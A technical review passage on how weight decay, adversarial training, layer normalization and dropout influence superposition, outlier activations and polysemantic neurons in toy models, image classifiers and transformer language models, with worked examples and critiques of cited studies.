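In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control the amount of superposition in a toy model. The model had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 neurons. In the main experiments, the frequency of feature i was proportional to 1/i, so the tenth feature was a tenth as common as the first. Each input contained one feature on average. The researchers varied the weight decay γ from −1 to 1. Positive values shrink all the weights slightly at every training step, as usual, while negative values move the length of each feature's weight vector towards 1.

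To measure superposition, they calculated the share of features whose directions were longer than 1/2. The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the exact cutoff mattered little, and shrinking the weights slightly affects this share less than it affects dimensions per feature. The model stored about as many features as it had neurons when weight decay was large, and nearly all the features when it was small or negative. The pattern held when they changed how steeply frequency fell from common to rare features.

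The results for negative γ need some caution. A rule that moves every length towards 1 will produce many lengths above 1/2 almost by construction, and the model can't necessarily recover a feature accurately just because its direction is long. Liu and colleagues also looked at the overlaps between directions. At γ = −1, close to m²/2 features had a length above 1, or about 760 for a layer of 39 neurons, and the overlaps among them were near the smallest that geometry allows. The remaining, rarer features overlapped more. Many of the added features were therefore well arranged, but "nearly all" is an upper estimate of the number that the model could recover accurately.

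Rare features go first because the benefit of storing a feature depends on its frequency, while the cost in weight decay does not. Let p be the frequency of a feature and s the squared length of its direction, and ignore interference and biases. In the experiments, a feature that is present has a random strength between 0 and 2, whose mean square is 4/3. Treating weight decay as a penalty on squared weights, the feature's share of the loss is

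(4/3)p(1 − s)² + (γ/2)s

The best squared length is s = 1 − 3γ/(16p), or zero if this is negative. A feature has a length above 1/2 only if p is greater than γ/4. With the frequencies above, p is about 0.134/i for the i-th most common feature, so a weight decay of γ = 0.001 would leave 534 features above the cutoff, and γ = 0.01 would leave 53. Common features barely change, and even at γ = 0.01 the most common one keeps a squared length of 0.99.

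The numbers would differ in the actual experiments, because features in a narrow layer also interfere with each other and because Liu and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient before applying the decay. The direction of the effect should still be the same, since a rare feature seldom appears in the training data to restore what the decay has removed. This matches Scherlis and colleagues' account, in which features whose benefit never reaches the shared level receive no capacity.

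A penalty on activations doesn't single out rare features in this way. If a feature is present in 1 percent of inputs, the network incurs the L1 penalty on that feature's activations only in those inputs, and storing the feature reduces the reconstruction error only in those inputs. As long as features seldom occur together, both effects scale with the feature's frequency, so frequency doesn't affect whether storing it lowers the total loss. Two networks with equally small activations could therefore store quite different features, depending on whether the penalty was on activations or on weights.

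Here, models with less superposition also had a higher loss than models of the same width with more. Under strong weight decay, the loss was close to the total contribution of the features that the model left out. For example, a layer of 50 neurons that perfectly stores the 50 most common of 1,000 features still misses the other 950, which account for 40 percent of all feature occurrences. The monosemantic networks of Jermyn and colleagues, however, performed no worse than polysemantic ones, provided they had enough neurons. A wide layer can align features with neurons without raising the loss, but dropping features usually raises it.

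It is uncertain whether ordinary weight decay has the same effect in larger networks. Liu and colleagues examined the output weights of four families of language models and concluded that all are in strong superposition, although none needed negative weight decay. They suggest that the loss function may be responsible. Language models learn by assigning probabilities to words, and giving a rare word a direction that points away from the others helps keep its probability low when it is not the right answer. The loss therefore favors keeping some weight on even a rarely used direction. The toy model's squared error favors this less, because an output of zero is already correct whenever a feature is absent.

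The hidden layer in these experiments is linear, so the number of polysemantic neurons is arbitrary, as in the original toy model.

### Fewer directions in weight space

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) seems at first to support the link between weight decay and the number of features. Xu trained small two-layer transformers on arithmetic with remainders (modulo 97). One set of networks learned to add and multiply two numbers, and another also learned to add their squares. Such networks often show grokking, which means they memorize their training examples and only much later, suddenly, start answering new ones correctly. Without weight decay, none of Xu's networks reached this second stage.

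Xu saved the weights at many points during training and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they had moved from their starting values. Xu then rebuilt the final network from the starting weights plus their movement along the top k directions. The table gives the smallest k at which the rebuilt network exceeded 90 percent accuracy on every task, averaged over three runs.

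| Weight decay | Directions, two tasks | Directions, three tasks | Steps to generalize, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 97,900 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 45,100 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 28,200 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 16,200 |
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 13,100 |

More weight decay generally meant fewer directions, though not at every step. With two tasks, the number rose again between weight decay values of 0.5 and 1.0, but each setting had three runs, so a difference of one direction is weak evidence. Xu describes weight decay as a compression pressure and the result as a compact superposition subspace in parameter space.

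In Xu's analysis, "superposition" refers to solutions for several tasks that share one set of weights, whereas Liu and colleagues count feature directions in a layer's activations. A direction in Xu's analysis is a pattern of change across all of the network's roughly 300,000 weights. Moving the weights along one such direction can alter every neuron and any number of features.

Xu's directions come from the whole course of training, so the number needed to rebuild the final network depends on how much the path through weight space bends. It does not measure how complicated the final network is. The difference between the final and the starting weights is a single vector, and that vector alone would always be enough to rebuild the network. With two tasks, networks at a weight decay of 0.1 took more than seven times as many steps to generalize as those at 1.0, which gave their paths more opportunity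 to bend.

Xu's other tests also give reason to doubt that the table shows a fall in the number of features. The changes to the weight matrices were not compact, since accuracy fell to about 1 percent, the level of guessing, when Xu kept only the 64 strongest of each change's 128 components. Keeping all 128 restored it to above 99 percent. These tests do not measure activations either, so the number of features in a layer could have risen, fallen or stayed the same as weight decay increased. Training identical sparse autoencoders on the activations at each setting, rescaled to a common scale, would give an estimate of that number to compare with the toy model.

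## Adversarial training

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, often invisible to people, that causes a network to give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition helps such attacks succeed. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition. It does in toy models, which store fewer features after adversarial training. In image classifiers, adversarial training can raise or lower the number of features, and few experiments have examined what single neurons respond to.

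### How small changes add up

In the toy model, the reading of feature 1 before the output ReLU is

b₁ + Σⱼ (W₁·Wⱼ)xⱼ

Let every direction have length 1. If no other direction overlaps with W₁, only x₁ affects this reading, and an attack that changes the input by a vector of length 0.1 can change the reading by at most 0.1.

Suppose that 20 neurons store 100 features whose directions are spread evenly. The squared overlaps of W₁ with all 100 directions, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5, so the other 99 overlaps have a typical size of 0.2. The best attack changes each input in proportion to its overlap. It changes x₁ by 0.045 and each of the others by about 0.009, in the direction given by the sign of the overlap. The reading moves by 0.1 × √5 = 0.22, and four fifths of this comes from features unrelated to feature 1. Overlap increases the effect even more if the attack can change every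 input by up to 0.01. The reading then moves by about 0.21, compared with 0.01 when nothing overlaps.

Ordinary inputs rarely cause this much interference, because few features are present at once and a slightly negative output bias removes small errors. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attack can overwhelm the bias by slightly activating many overlapping features.

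In the evenly spread code, the largest squared shift in one reading is proportional to the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found a similar relationship in trained toy models. As superposition formed, the models' vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension.

Each stored feature gives an attacker another input that can be changed to interfere with the other features. Storing 60 features instead of 100 would lower the largest shift an attack can cause from 0.22 to 0.17, but the model would miss the other 40 whenever they occurred. Ordinary training puts less pressure on the model to drop features, because average interference is small when features are sparse.

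### Attacks on classifiers

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks exploit these overlaps. They trained small linear networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When the hidden layer had as many neurons as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had a third as many, attacks succeeded, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction predicted from the overlaps. In a linear network, however, the predicted direction is close to the gradient that the attack follows anyway, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

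Their vision transformers provide a better test. An attack that makes the network mistake a truck for a car also shifts the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. On CIFAR-10, when the layer before the output had only two neurons, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, one per class, the correlation was 0.16.

Weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the layer. In a transformer without a narrow layer, raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions holding most of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong weight decay makes the toy model store fewer features, but a classifier still has to distinguish all ten classes, so the classes' directions can overlap more. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable,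 but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

### Fewer features in toy models

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training as a way to reduce superposition. It worked, but eliminating superposition took attacks as large as 80 percent of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis studied the effect more fully, using attacks of 10 percent of the input's length. Their models had 20 hidden neurons and 100 equally important features, which were present between 10 and 100 percent of the time. Half of the training loss came from clean inputs and half from attacked ones.

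At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In the pair of models examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large without adversarial training. The arrangements of features were otherwise very similar.

Some of this reduction could come from shorter feature directions. Gorton and Lewis measured the squared norm of the weights, which shorter directions lower without removing any features. Shorter directions also reduce the overlaps and make the output less sensitive to attack, so adversarial training could favor them.

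The number of features per dimension did not fully determine vulnerability either. Vulnerability dipped at the sparsity where models arranged their features in opposite pairs. In such a pair, a change that raises one output pushes the other down, and the ReLU keeps that other output at zero. This may limit how far an error spreads.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a paper from August 2026, reproduces the result with the same model and the same measure of superposition. It also counts dropped features, which are those with directions shorter than 0.01. This count would change little if adversarial training only shortened the directions somewhat. At all four sparsities compared (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90), the adversarially trained model had less superposition and dropped more features than the model with standard training.

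The choice of sparsities makes this consistency less informative. The paper leaves out values of 0.7 and below, where both models drop most features, and values of 0.98 and above, where both keep all of them. It describes the four remaining values as the range in which adversarial training consistently drops more features. The experiment therefore shows that the effect occurs at some sparsities, but not that it occurs at most of them.

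A second experiment tested which features disappear. It multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that an attack could easily disrupt the weak ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity, while the ordinary model dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 or 0.90.

The result is clear but unsurprising. At a sparsity of 0.90, an attack of the permitted size has a length of roughly 0.9, and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack can easily erase a weak feature or create a false one. A harder test would use features that differ less in strength.

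The paper also reports that dropped features overlap more harmfully with other features than kept features do. This is weaker evidence about why features disappear, because the paper rescales the feature directions before comparing them. A direction shorter than 0.01 hardly interferes with other features before it is rescaled.

Less superposition in these models means that they store fewer features, which does not necessarily make their neurons less polysemantic. If a layer of 20 neurons goes from 100 features to 60, it still has three features per neuron. Because the hidden layer is linear and the attack changes only the input, rotating the hidden layer changes neither the clean loss nor the adversarial loss. Adversarial training therefore does not favor aligning this model's features with its neurons. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* leaves open whether the reduction makes real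 networks easier to interpret.

### More features in some classifiers

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction in image classifiers and found that adversarial training could also increase the number of effective features, which they estimated with an entropy-based measure from sparse autoencoders. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes from two to ten, the attack strength ε from 0 to 0.3, and the network width.

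With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features up to twofold. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60 percent, particularly in early layers. Single-layer networks with only eight neurons or filters lost features regardless of the number of classes, while the widest ones, with 512 neurons or 64 filters, gained features even with ten classes.

To summarize these effects, they fitted a line to the feature count as ε increased and divided its slope by the count at ε = 0. A normalized slope of 1 means that raising ε by 0.1 adds a tenth of the original count. The table shows how the normalized slope varied with the task and the network.

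| Change | Networks | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| One step up in number of classes (2, 3, 5, 10) | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks | −0.745 ± 0.122 |
| One log unit of width | Single-layer networks on MNIST | +0.220 ± 0.037 |
| One log unit of width | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | +31.0 ± 2.0 |

The three steps from two classes to ten lower the slope by about 2.2, a difference of about two thirds of the original count at ε = 0.3. The ResNet figure is harder to interpret. At double width the slope approached 80, which would mean about 25 times as many features at ε = 0.3, but the largest reported increase in any layer is fourfold. The figure is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

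The averages also don't show differences between layers of the same network. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained features. The slope for the whole network gives more weight to layers with more parameters, so it mostly reflects the last of ResNet-18's four stages, which has about three quarters of the network's parameters. A straight-line fit can also miss a reversal like the one seen with three classes, where weak attacks increased the number of features and strong ones reduced it below the starting level.

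Bereska and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it withstand attacks, while one with too little has to give up some features. They could not explain several exceptions, including two-class networks that sometimes had fewer features than three-class ones.

### Can both results be right?

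The toy-model result fits this account, since a model with 100 features and 20 neurons has little capacity to spare and should lose features. But the toy model could not have shown the opposite result, because its task is to reproduce a fixed list of features, and a new defensive feature would not help. A classifier only has to get the class right, which it can do with additional or different features. The difference in task may therefore matter as much as the difference in capacity.

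Gorton and Lewis also found signs of less superposition in a real classifier, ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They put the activations on a common scale, then trained sparse autoencoders that used only the 8, 16 or 32 strongest latents for each input. More robust networks had lower reconstruction error. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 networks gained features, so the two results are compatible with the capacity account.

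They may also be compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a layer has 100 latents, each active on its own in 1 percent of inputs. It has 100 effective features, and an autoencoder that keeps eight latents per input can reconstruct every input. If the layer instead has 20 equally strong latents that are all active on every input, it has only 20 effective features, but keeping eight of them loses more than half of the activation. Adversarial training could therefore raise the number of effective features and lower the reconstruction error in the same network.

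Neither measure shows that superposition has changed. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause for the lower error, but a layer that stores fewer features would be easier to reconstruct even if it had never been in superposition. A change in the number of effective features has the same limitation, as it did with dropout. Capacity is a plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but a proper test would apply both measures to each of a set of networks that vary in width and number of classes.

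### Little evidence on single neurons

There is little direct evidence on whether adversarial training makes neurons less polysemantic. The theoretical case is stronger for networks with a nonlinearity at each hidden neuron than for the linear layer of the toy model. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a two-layer network whose neurons output zero unless their input is strong enough. Suppose an input contains 10 of 1,000 features. If each neuron carries one feature, only the neurons for those ten respond, so an attack can act through ten features, and its largest effect is proportional to √10, or about 3.2. If each neuron mixes four features, the neurons that respond can also carry up to 30 absent features. An attack can then act through up to 40 features, and its largest effect can reach √40, or about 6.3, on the same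 scale.

A proof shows that many networks with almost the lowest possible clean loss have neurons that carry more than one feature. When the adversarial loss is almost as low as possible, only a vanishing share of neurons do. The proof assumes many more neurons than features, and it describes near-optimal networks rather than the ones training finds.

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies training itself in a similar two-layer network. It proves that ordinary training leaves many neurons with one main feature and a faint mixture of many others. The mixture hardly matters on clean inputs, where few features are present, but an attack can activate all of it at once. Adversarial training removes most of the mixture. In their account, the network neither learns new robust features nor discards fragile ones, whereas the toy model discards many. The difference may again come from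 capacity, since their network has more neurons than features and so doesn't have to drop any.

In experiments on AlexNet and ResNet-34 with CIFAR-10, most neurons' weights kept roughly the same direction when adversarial training followed ordinary training. This fits the idea that adversarial training cleans up existing neurons, but similar weights don't show that a neuron responds to a single feature.

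Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) made the most direct measurements in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They applied Network Dissection to AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each with and without adversarial training, and counted the concepts that each unit matched with an IoU of at least 0.01. The average number of concepts per unit fell from 26.07 to 22.43 with adversarial training, and ResNet-50 showed a similar trend.

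Units that were slightly less polysemantic might produce a decrease of 14 percent, but the cutoff is only a quarter of the usual one, so a monosemantic unit for blue could match "sky", "sea" and several other concepts. The robust networks were also much less accurate on clean images (57.9 percent against 76.1 for ResNet-50), so some of the difference may be due to what they failed to learn.

Adversarial training changed the kinds of concepts detected more than their number. In GoogLeNet, it doubled the number of color detectors and increased texture detectors by 34 percent, while reducing object detectors by 20 percent and part detectors by 26 percent. Units that detect simpler features are not necessarily more monosemantic. In the scene-trained AlexNet discussed earlier, people accepted far fewer of the automatic labels for texture units than for object units.

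*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that neurons learned more robust concepts with adversarial training. Its method also trained the network to represent real and adversarial images consistently, so adversarial examples alone may not explain the improvement.

In tests with people, adversarial training did little to make units easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants images that activate a unit strongly or weakly and asked which of two new images would activate it more. They tested 84 units from each of nine networks, including a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. When the example images were photographs, training method made little or no difference to participants' accuracy.

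The robust ResNet-50 did significantly better than the standard one when the examples were synthetic images, generated by adjusting pixels to activate the unit as strongly as possible. In an ordinary network, this procedure tends to produce noise-like adversarial patterns, so the improvement may come from clearer images rather than less polysemantic neurons. The test can also miss polysemanticity. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, and the examples include both, a participant can choose correctly every time.

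## Normalization and dropout in transformer language models

Language models normalize their activations differently from most image classifiers, and the largest ones rarely use dropout. Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. Attention layers carry information between tokens. MLP layers multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinearity and multiply the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinearity are the activations of the MLP neurons, which are the neurons researchers usually mean when they discuss polysemanticity in language models.

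Normalization usually acts on the residual stream just before it enters a layer. Most experiments on normalization have therefore measured residual-stream coordinates. These measurements give only indirect evidence about MLP neurons.

### Which steps depend on the neuron axes

For a vector x with d coordinates, layer normalization computes

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / √(σ² + ε) + b

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d coordinates, **1** is a vector of ones, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The network learns the scale g and the shift b, and ε is a small constant. RMSNorm, a common alternative, leaves out the mean and the shift:

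RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) splits layer normalization into a projection, a rescaling, a stretch along the axes and a shift. Rotating the input shows which of these steps depend on the axes. The division in RMSNorm doesn't depend on them, because a rotation Q leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so dividing Qx by its norm gives the same result as dividing x by its norm and then rotating.

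Subtracting the mean removes the component of x along (1, 1, …, 1). This direction makes the same angle with every axis, so removing it doesn't single out any individual neuron. In a residual stream with 1,280 coordinates, the 1,279 dimensions orthogonal to this direction can be rotated among themselves without affecting the mean subtraction.

The learned scale does depend on the axes. With g = (2, 1), stretching the vector (1, 0) and then rotating it by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), while rotating first and then stretching gives (1.41, 0.71). But Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the scale, the shift and the mean subtraction can be folded into neighboring weight matrices. The scale therefore doesn't let the network compute any additional functions, and it can favor the axes only through its effect on training.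 The division by the norm, unlike the division in batch normalization, can't be folded away because the divisor is different for every token.

### Why a few coordinates become very large

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This suggests that the coordinates are not arbitrary, because if they were, a large feature would almost always be spread over many of them. The result is unexpected because, apart from normalization, layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, which can absorb any rotation.

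In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had absolute values that sometimes exceeded 6. To measure the effect without a cutoff, they calculated the kurtosis of each token vector's coordinates and averaged it over tokens. Features in random directions should give a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations lowered it to almost exactly 3.

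They first replaced layer normalization with a version of RMSNorm that had one learned scale for the whole vector, so that no step depended on the axes. The large coordinates remained. They then rotated the residual stream of this trained model and adjusted every matrix to match. The loss hardly changed, which argues against rounding error as the cause of the large coordinates. Brown and colleagues found the opposite in a convolutional network, where retraining could not undo a rotation of the inputs to the ReLUs.

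In another model, a fixed random rotation separated the residual stream's coordinates from those in which the layers computed. Large values appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the stream's. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers. Adam adjusts the step size of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the axes along which the weights are stored.

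Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this on a 12-million-parameter model. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so that a normal distribution scores 0) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't adapt the step size for each parameter. Both models reached the same loss, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps.

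Normalization still has a part in this. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, used a different kurtosis. If sⱼ is the typical size of coordinate j over many inputs, they compute

K = mean(sⱼ⁴) / mean(sⱼ²)²

which is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and d when a single one dominates. With every form of normalization they tried, K peaked at more than 10,000 times its value at the start of training. The form with no learned scale or shift had the highest peak, so those parameters cannot be the main cause.

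Removing the normalization layers sharply reduced K. To keep training stable without them, each layer's contribution to the residual stream was made smaller and the size of the attention scores was controlled. At 7 billion parameters, K peaked below 10 in the model without normalization layers, compared with more than 600 in an ordinary transformer, and the two models had similar losses. In a smaller model with ordinary normalization, replacing Adam with SOAP, which makes Adam's adjustments along rotated axes, also reduced K, from 61.4 to 5.1.

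He and colleagues suggest that the largest outliers come from an interaction between normalization and optimizers like Adam. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Elhage and colleagues made normalization independent of the axes but still divided by the norm. Dividing by the norm may lead a network to develop very large activations along some direction, while Adam aligns that direction with an axis. If so, a model trained with gradient descent could have equally large activations along a direction between the axes, where neither kurtosis measure would reveal them.

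### Large coordinates that rescale the others

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, propose a reason why networks make a direction large. In several open-weight models, the same few coordinates were large for nearly every token, whatever the text. The learned RMSNorm scales for these coordinates were tiny, as low as 0.004 in one model, where most other scales were close to 1. The network therefore makes these coordinates large and then almost cancels them, so their main effect is to increase the number by which RMSNorm divides every coordinate.

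For example, suppose a vector has 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size a. At a = 1, RMSNorm leaves the vector unchanged. At a = 100, RMSNorm divides by 3.3, which shrinks the other 999 coordinates to 0.30 and the large one to 30. A learned scale of 0.006 then reduces the large one to 0.18. By changing a, the network can control the size of the other coordinates that the next layer receives.

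Qiu and colleagues tested this in models with 2 billion parameters. Limiting all activations to 100 made training diverge. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that acts on each coordinate separately lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 73, but raised the loss from 1.96 to 2.22. In models that already had gates in their attention layers, adding a small learned gate after each RMSNorm gave the network another way to rescale its activations. This lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. Networks seem to need some way to rescale their activations or control their size, but not the outliers themselves. This would also explain how He and colleagues could remove the normalization layers without raising the loss, since they had added other controls.

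A coordinate can therefore be very important to a network without representing a feature. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) set the layer-normalization scales and shifts of two outlier coordinates to zero throughout BERT-base, an early language model from Google. Zeroing these 48 parameters, out of more than 100 million, raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing the same number of other normalization parameters raised it only to 2.31. But when they disabled the outliers before fine-tuning the model on a task, most of the damage disappeared.

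### Why kurtosis does not show monosemanticity

High kurtosis shows that some axes are special, but it does not show that each axis represents a single feature. Suppose 999 coordinates of a token's vector follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as they would if features pointed in random directions. If the last coordinate is 20, the kurtosis of the whole vector rises from 3 to about 83, but the other 999 coordinates still mix features as much as before. If the last coordinate is 20 for every token, it also carries no information about the text.

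Some large coordinates may still correspond to features. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with these coordinates, but they give no figures. Even if so, this would apply to a few coordinates of the residual stream, not to MLP neurons.

### Softmax linear units

The most direct evidence on MLP neurons comes from an attempt to design a more interpretable activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity with

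SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

where softmax turns the inputs of all the neurons in the layer into positive weights that add up to 1. Large inputs get most of the weight, so neurons compete. In a layer of eight neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives an output of length 3.5. The input (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) is just as long, but its output has a length of only 0.9. The function therefore favors features that lie on a single neuron.

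On its own, this change made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding layer normalization after the activation function restored their performance. To measure interpretability, three of the researchers looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from.

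In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of neurons passed with the new function and its extra normalization, compared with about 35 percent in ordinary models. With 240 neurons of each kind, this difference is more than five times its standard error. At 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent, but with only 60 neurons of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

One 16-layer model had the extra layer normalization but the ordinary activation function, and its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two models. Elhage and colleagues take this as a sign that the normalization alone may provide part of the benefit. The evidence is weak because the gain was only about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 points for two samples of 60 neurons.

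The extra normalization may also have allowed mixed features to persist. Multiplying a vector by a positive number barely changes the result of layer normalization. In the eight-neuron example, the outputs of length 3.5 and 0.9 both have length 2.8 after normalization. A feature spread over many neurons can thus produce small activations that look unimportant, then regain its full strength when they are normalized. The researchers measured interpretability before normalization, where such features are hardest to see.

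They found some evidence of this in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalization than before it. This check covered one neuron, and the sorting was not blind.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron that is monosemantic when strongly active may respond to other things when weakly active. Network Dissection has the same problem because it only counts activations above a cutoff. The experiment is good evidence that architecture can change what strongly activates a neuron, but much weaker evidence that it reduces polysemanticity over the neuron's whole range of activation.

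Even in ordinary language models, MLP neurons may be more useful for interpretability than these percentages suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and use neurons to trace how a model arrives at its outputs. Sparsity here refers to how few units are needed, so each neuron could still respond to several features.

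### GPT-2 without layer normalization

Removing normalization from a trained model can show what its neurons used it for. Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the token-specific divisor with a fixed average in one normalization step at a time, and continued training so the model could adapt. On filtered web text, the final models' losses were only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model of the same size with layer normalization.

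The neurons that changed most clearly were a small group in the last MLP layer called confidence neurons. These neurons have large output weights but change the scores of all possible next tokens by nearly the same amount, which hardly affects the probabilities. They affect the probabilities indirectly through layer normalization. They make the residual stream vector longer, which increases the number that layer normalization divides by and shrinks the differences between scores. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving both scores lowers this to 0.73.

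Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without layer normalization, which was also more confident in its predictions. In a control model that had extra training but kept layer normalization, the replacement had a smaller effect than in the original, so some of the change came from the extra training.

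Confidence neurons complicate counts of polysemantic neurons. A neuron that fires wherever the next word is hard to predict could respond to legal texts, recipes and computer code. It would look polysemantic if judged by its inputs, although it has a single function. Layer normalization makes such neurons useful, so it could increase the number of neurons that look polysemantic without making the network pack more features into them.

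Baroni and colleagues did not measure polysemanticity. Their method also could not have shown how normalization shapes features during training, because the models had learned their features with layer normalization and then adapted to its absence over 300 to 800 training steps. Comparing language models trained from the start with and without normalization, to the same loss, would be closer to the AlexNet and VGG experiments on batch normalization.

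### Which language models use dropout

According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-2, BERT and T5 all used a dropout rate of 0.1. The report on Meta's open-weight LLaMA models does not mention dropout, and developers of large language models now generally train without it. These models usually see each training text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit.

Dropout therefore cannot be necessary for polysemantic neurons, which are common in large language models. Dropout could still affect polysemanticity in the models that use it, but a rate of 0.1 is far below the rates in the AlexNet and VGG-13 experiments.

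Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with and without dropout. The models trained without it had lower losses. The researchers then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, which edits a model's weights, succeeded more often in those trained without dropout. The success rate did not differ significantly with ReFT, which edits activations.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit misses some of them. This resembles the copying that Morcos and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. But Liu and colleagues did not look for copies, and facts spread over polysemantic neurons could be just as hard to edit. The models without dropout had also learned their task better, which may have made their facts easier to change.

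He and colleagues provide a different comparison. They trained language models with 125 million parameters in three architectures, with dropout and without it.

| Architecture | K with dropout | K without | Perplexity with dropout | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 25.6 | 46.7 | 16.00 | 15.53 |
| With gates in attention | 4.5 | 28.8 | 15.63 | 15.08 |
| Without the usual normalization layers | 3.6 | 7.1 | 15.64 | 15.15 |

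Removing dropout lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in all three architectures, but it also made the coordinates more unequal in size. This could be because dropout adds a penalty for a linear decoder that favors even contributions from the coordinates. K measures only how unequal the coordinates are in size, so a lower K does not show whether dropout mixed features or separated them.

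### Self-repair without dropout

In language models, later components often compensate when an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss, even in models trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout might seem an obvious cause, since it trains networks with parts missing.

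In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another, sometimes overshooting the original effect. It came partly from small sets of neurons and partly from the final layer normalization.

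Layer normalization can partly compensate for the removal of an attention head, even if the model has no spare copy of any feature. Suppose a head adds a vector of length 5 to a residual stream, perpendicular to the rest, which has length 10. Removing the head reduces the total length from 11.2 to 10, so normalization makes everything else 12 percent larger. If the other components raise the score of the same next token as the missing head did, this makes up for some of the loss.

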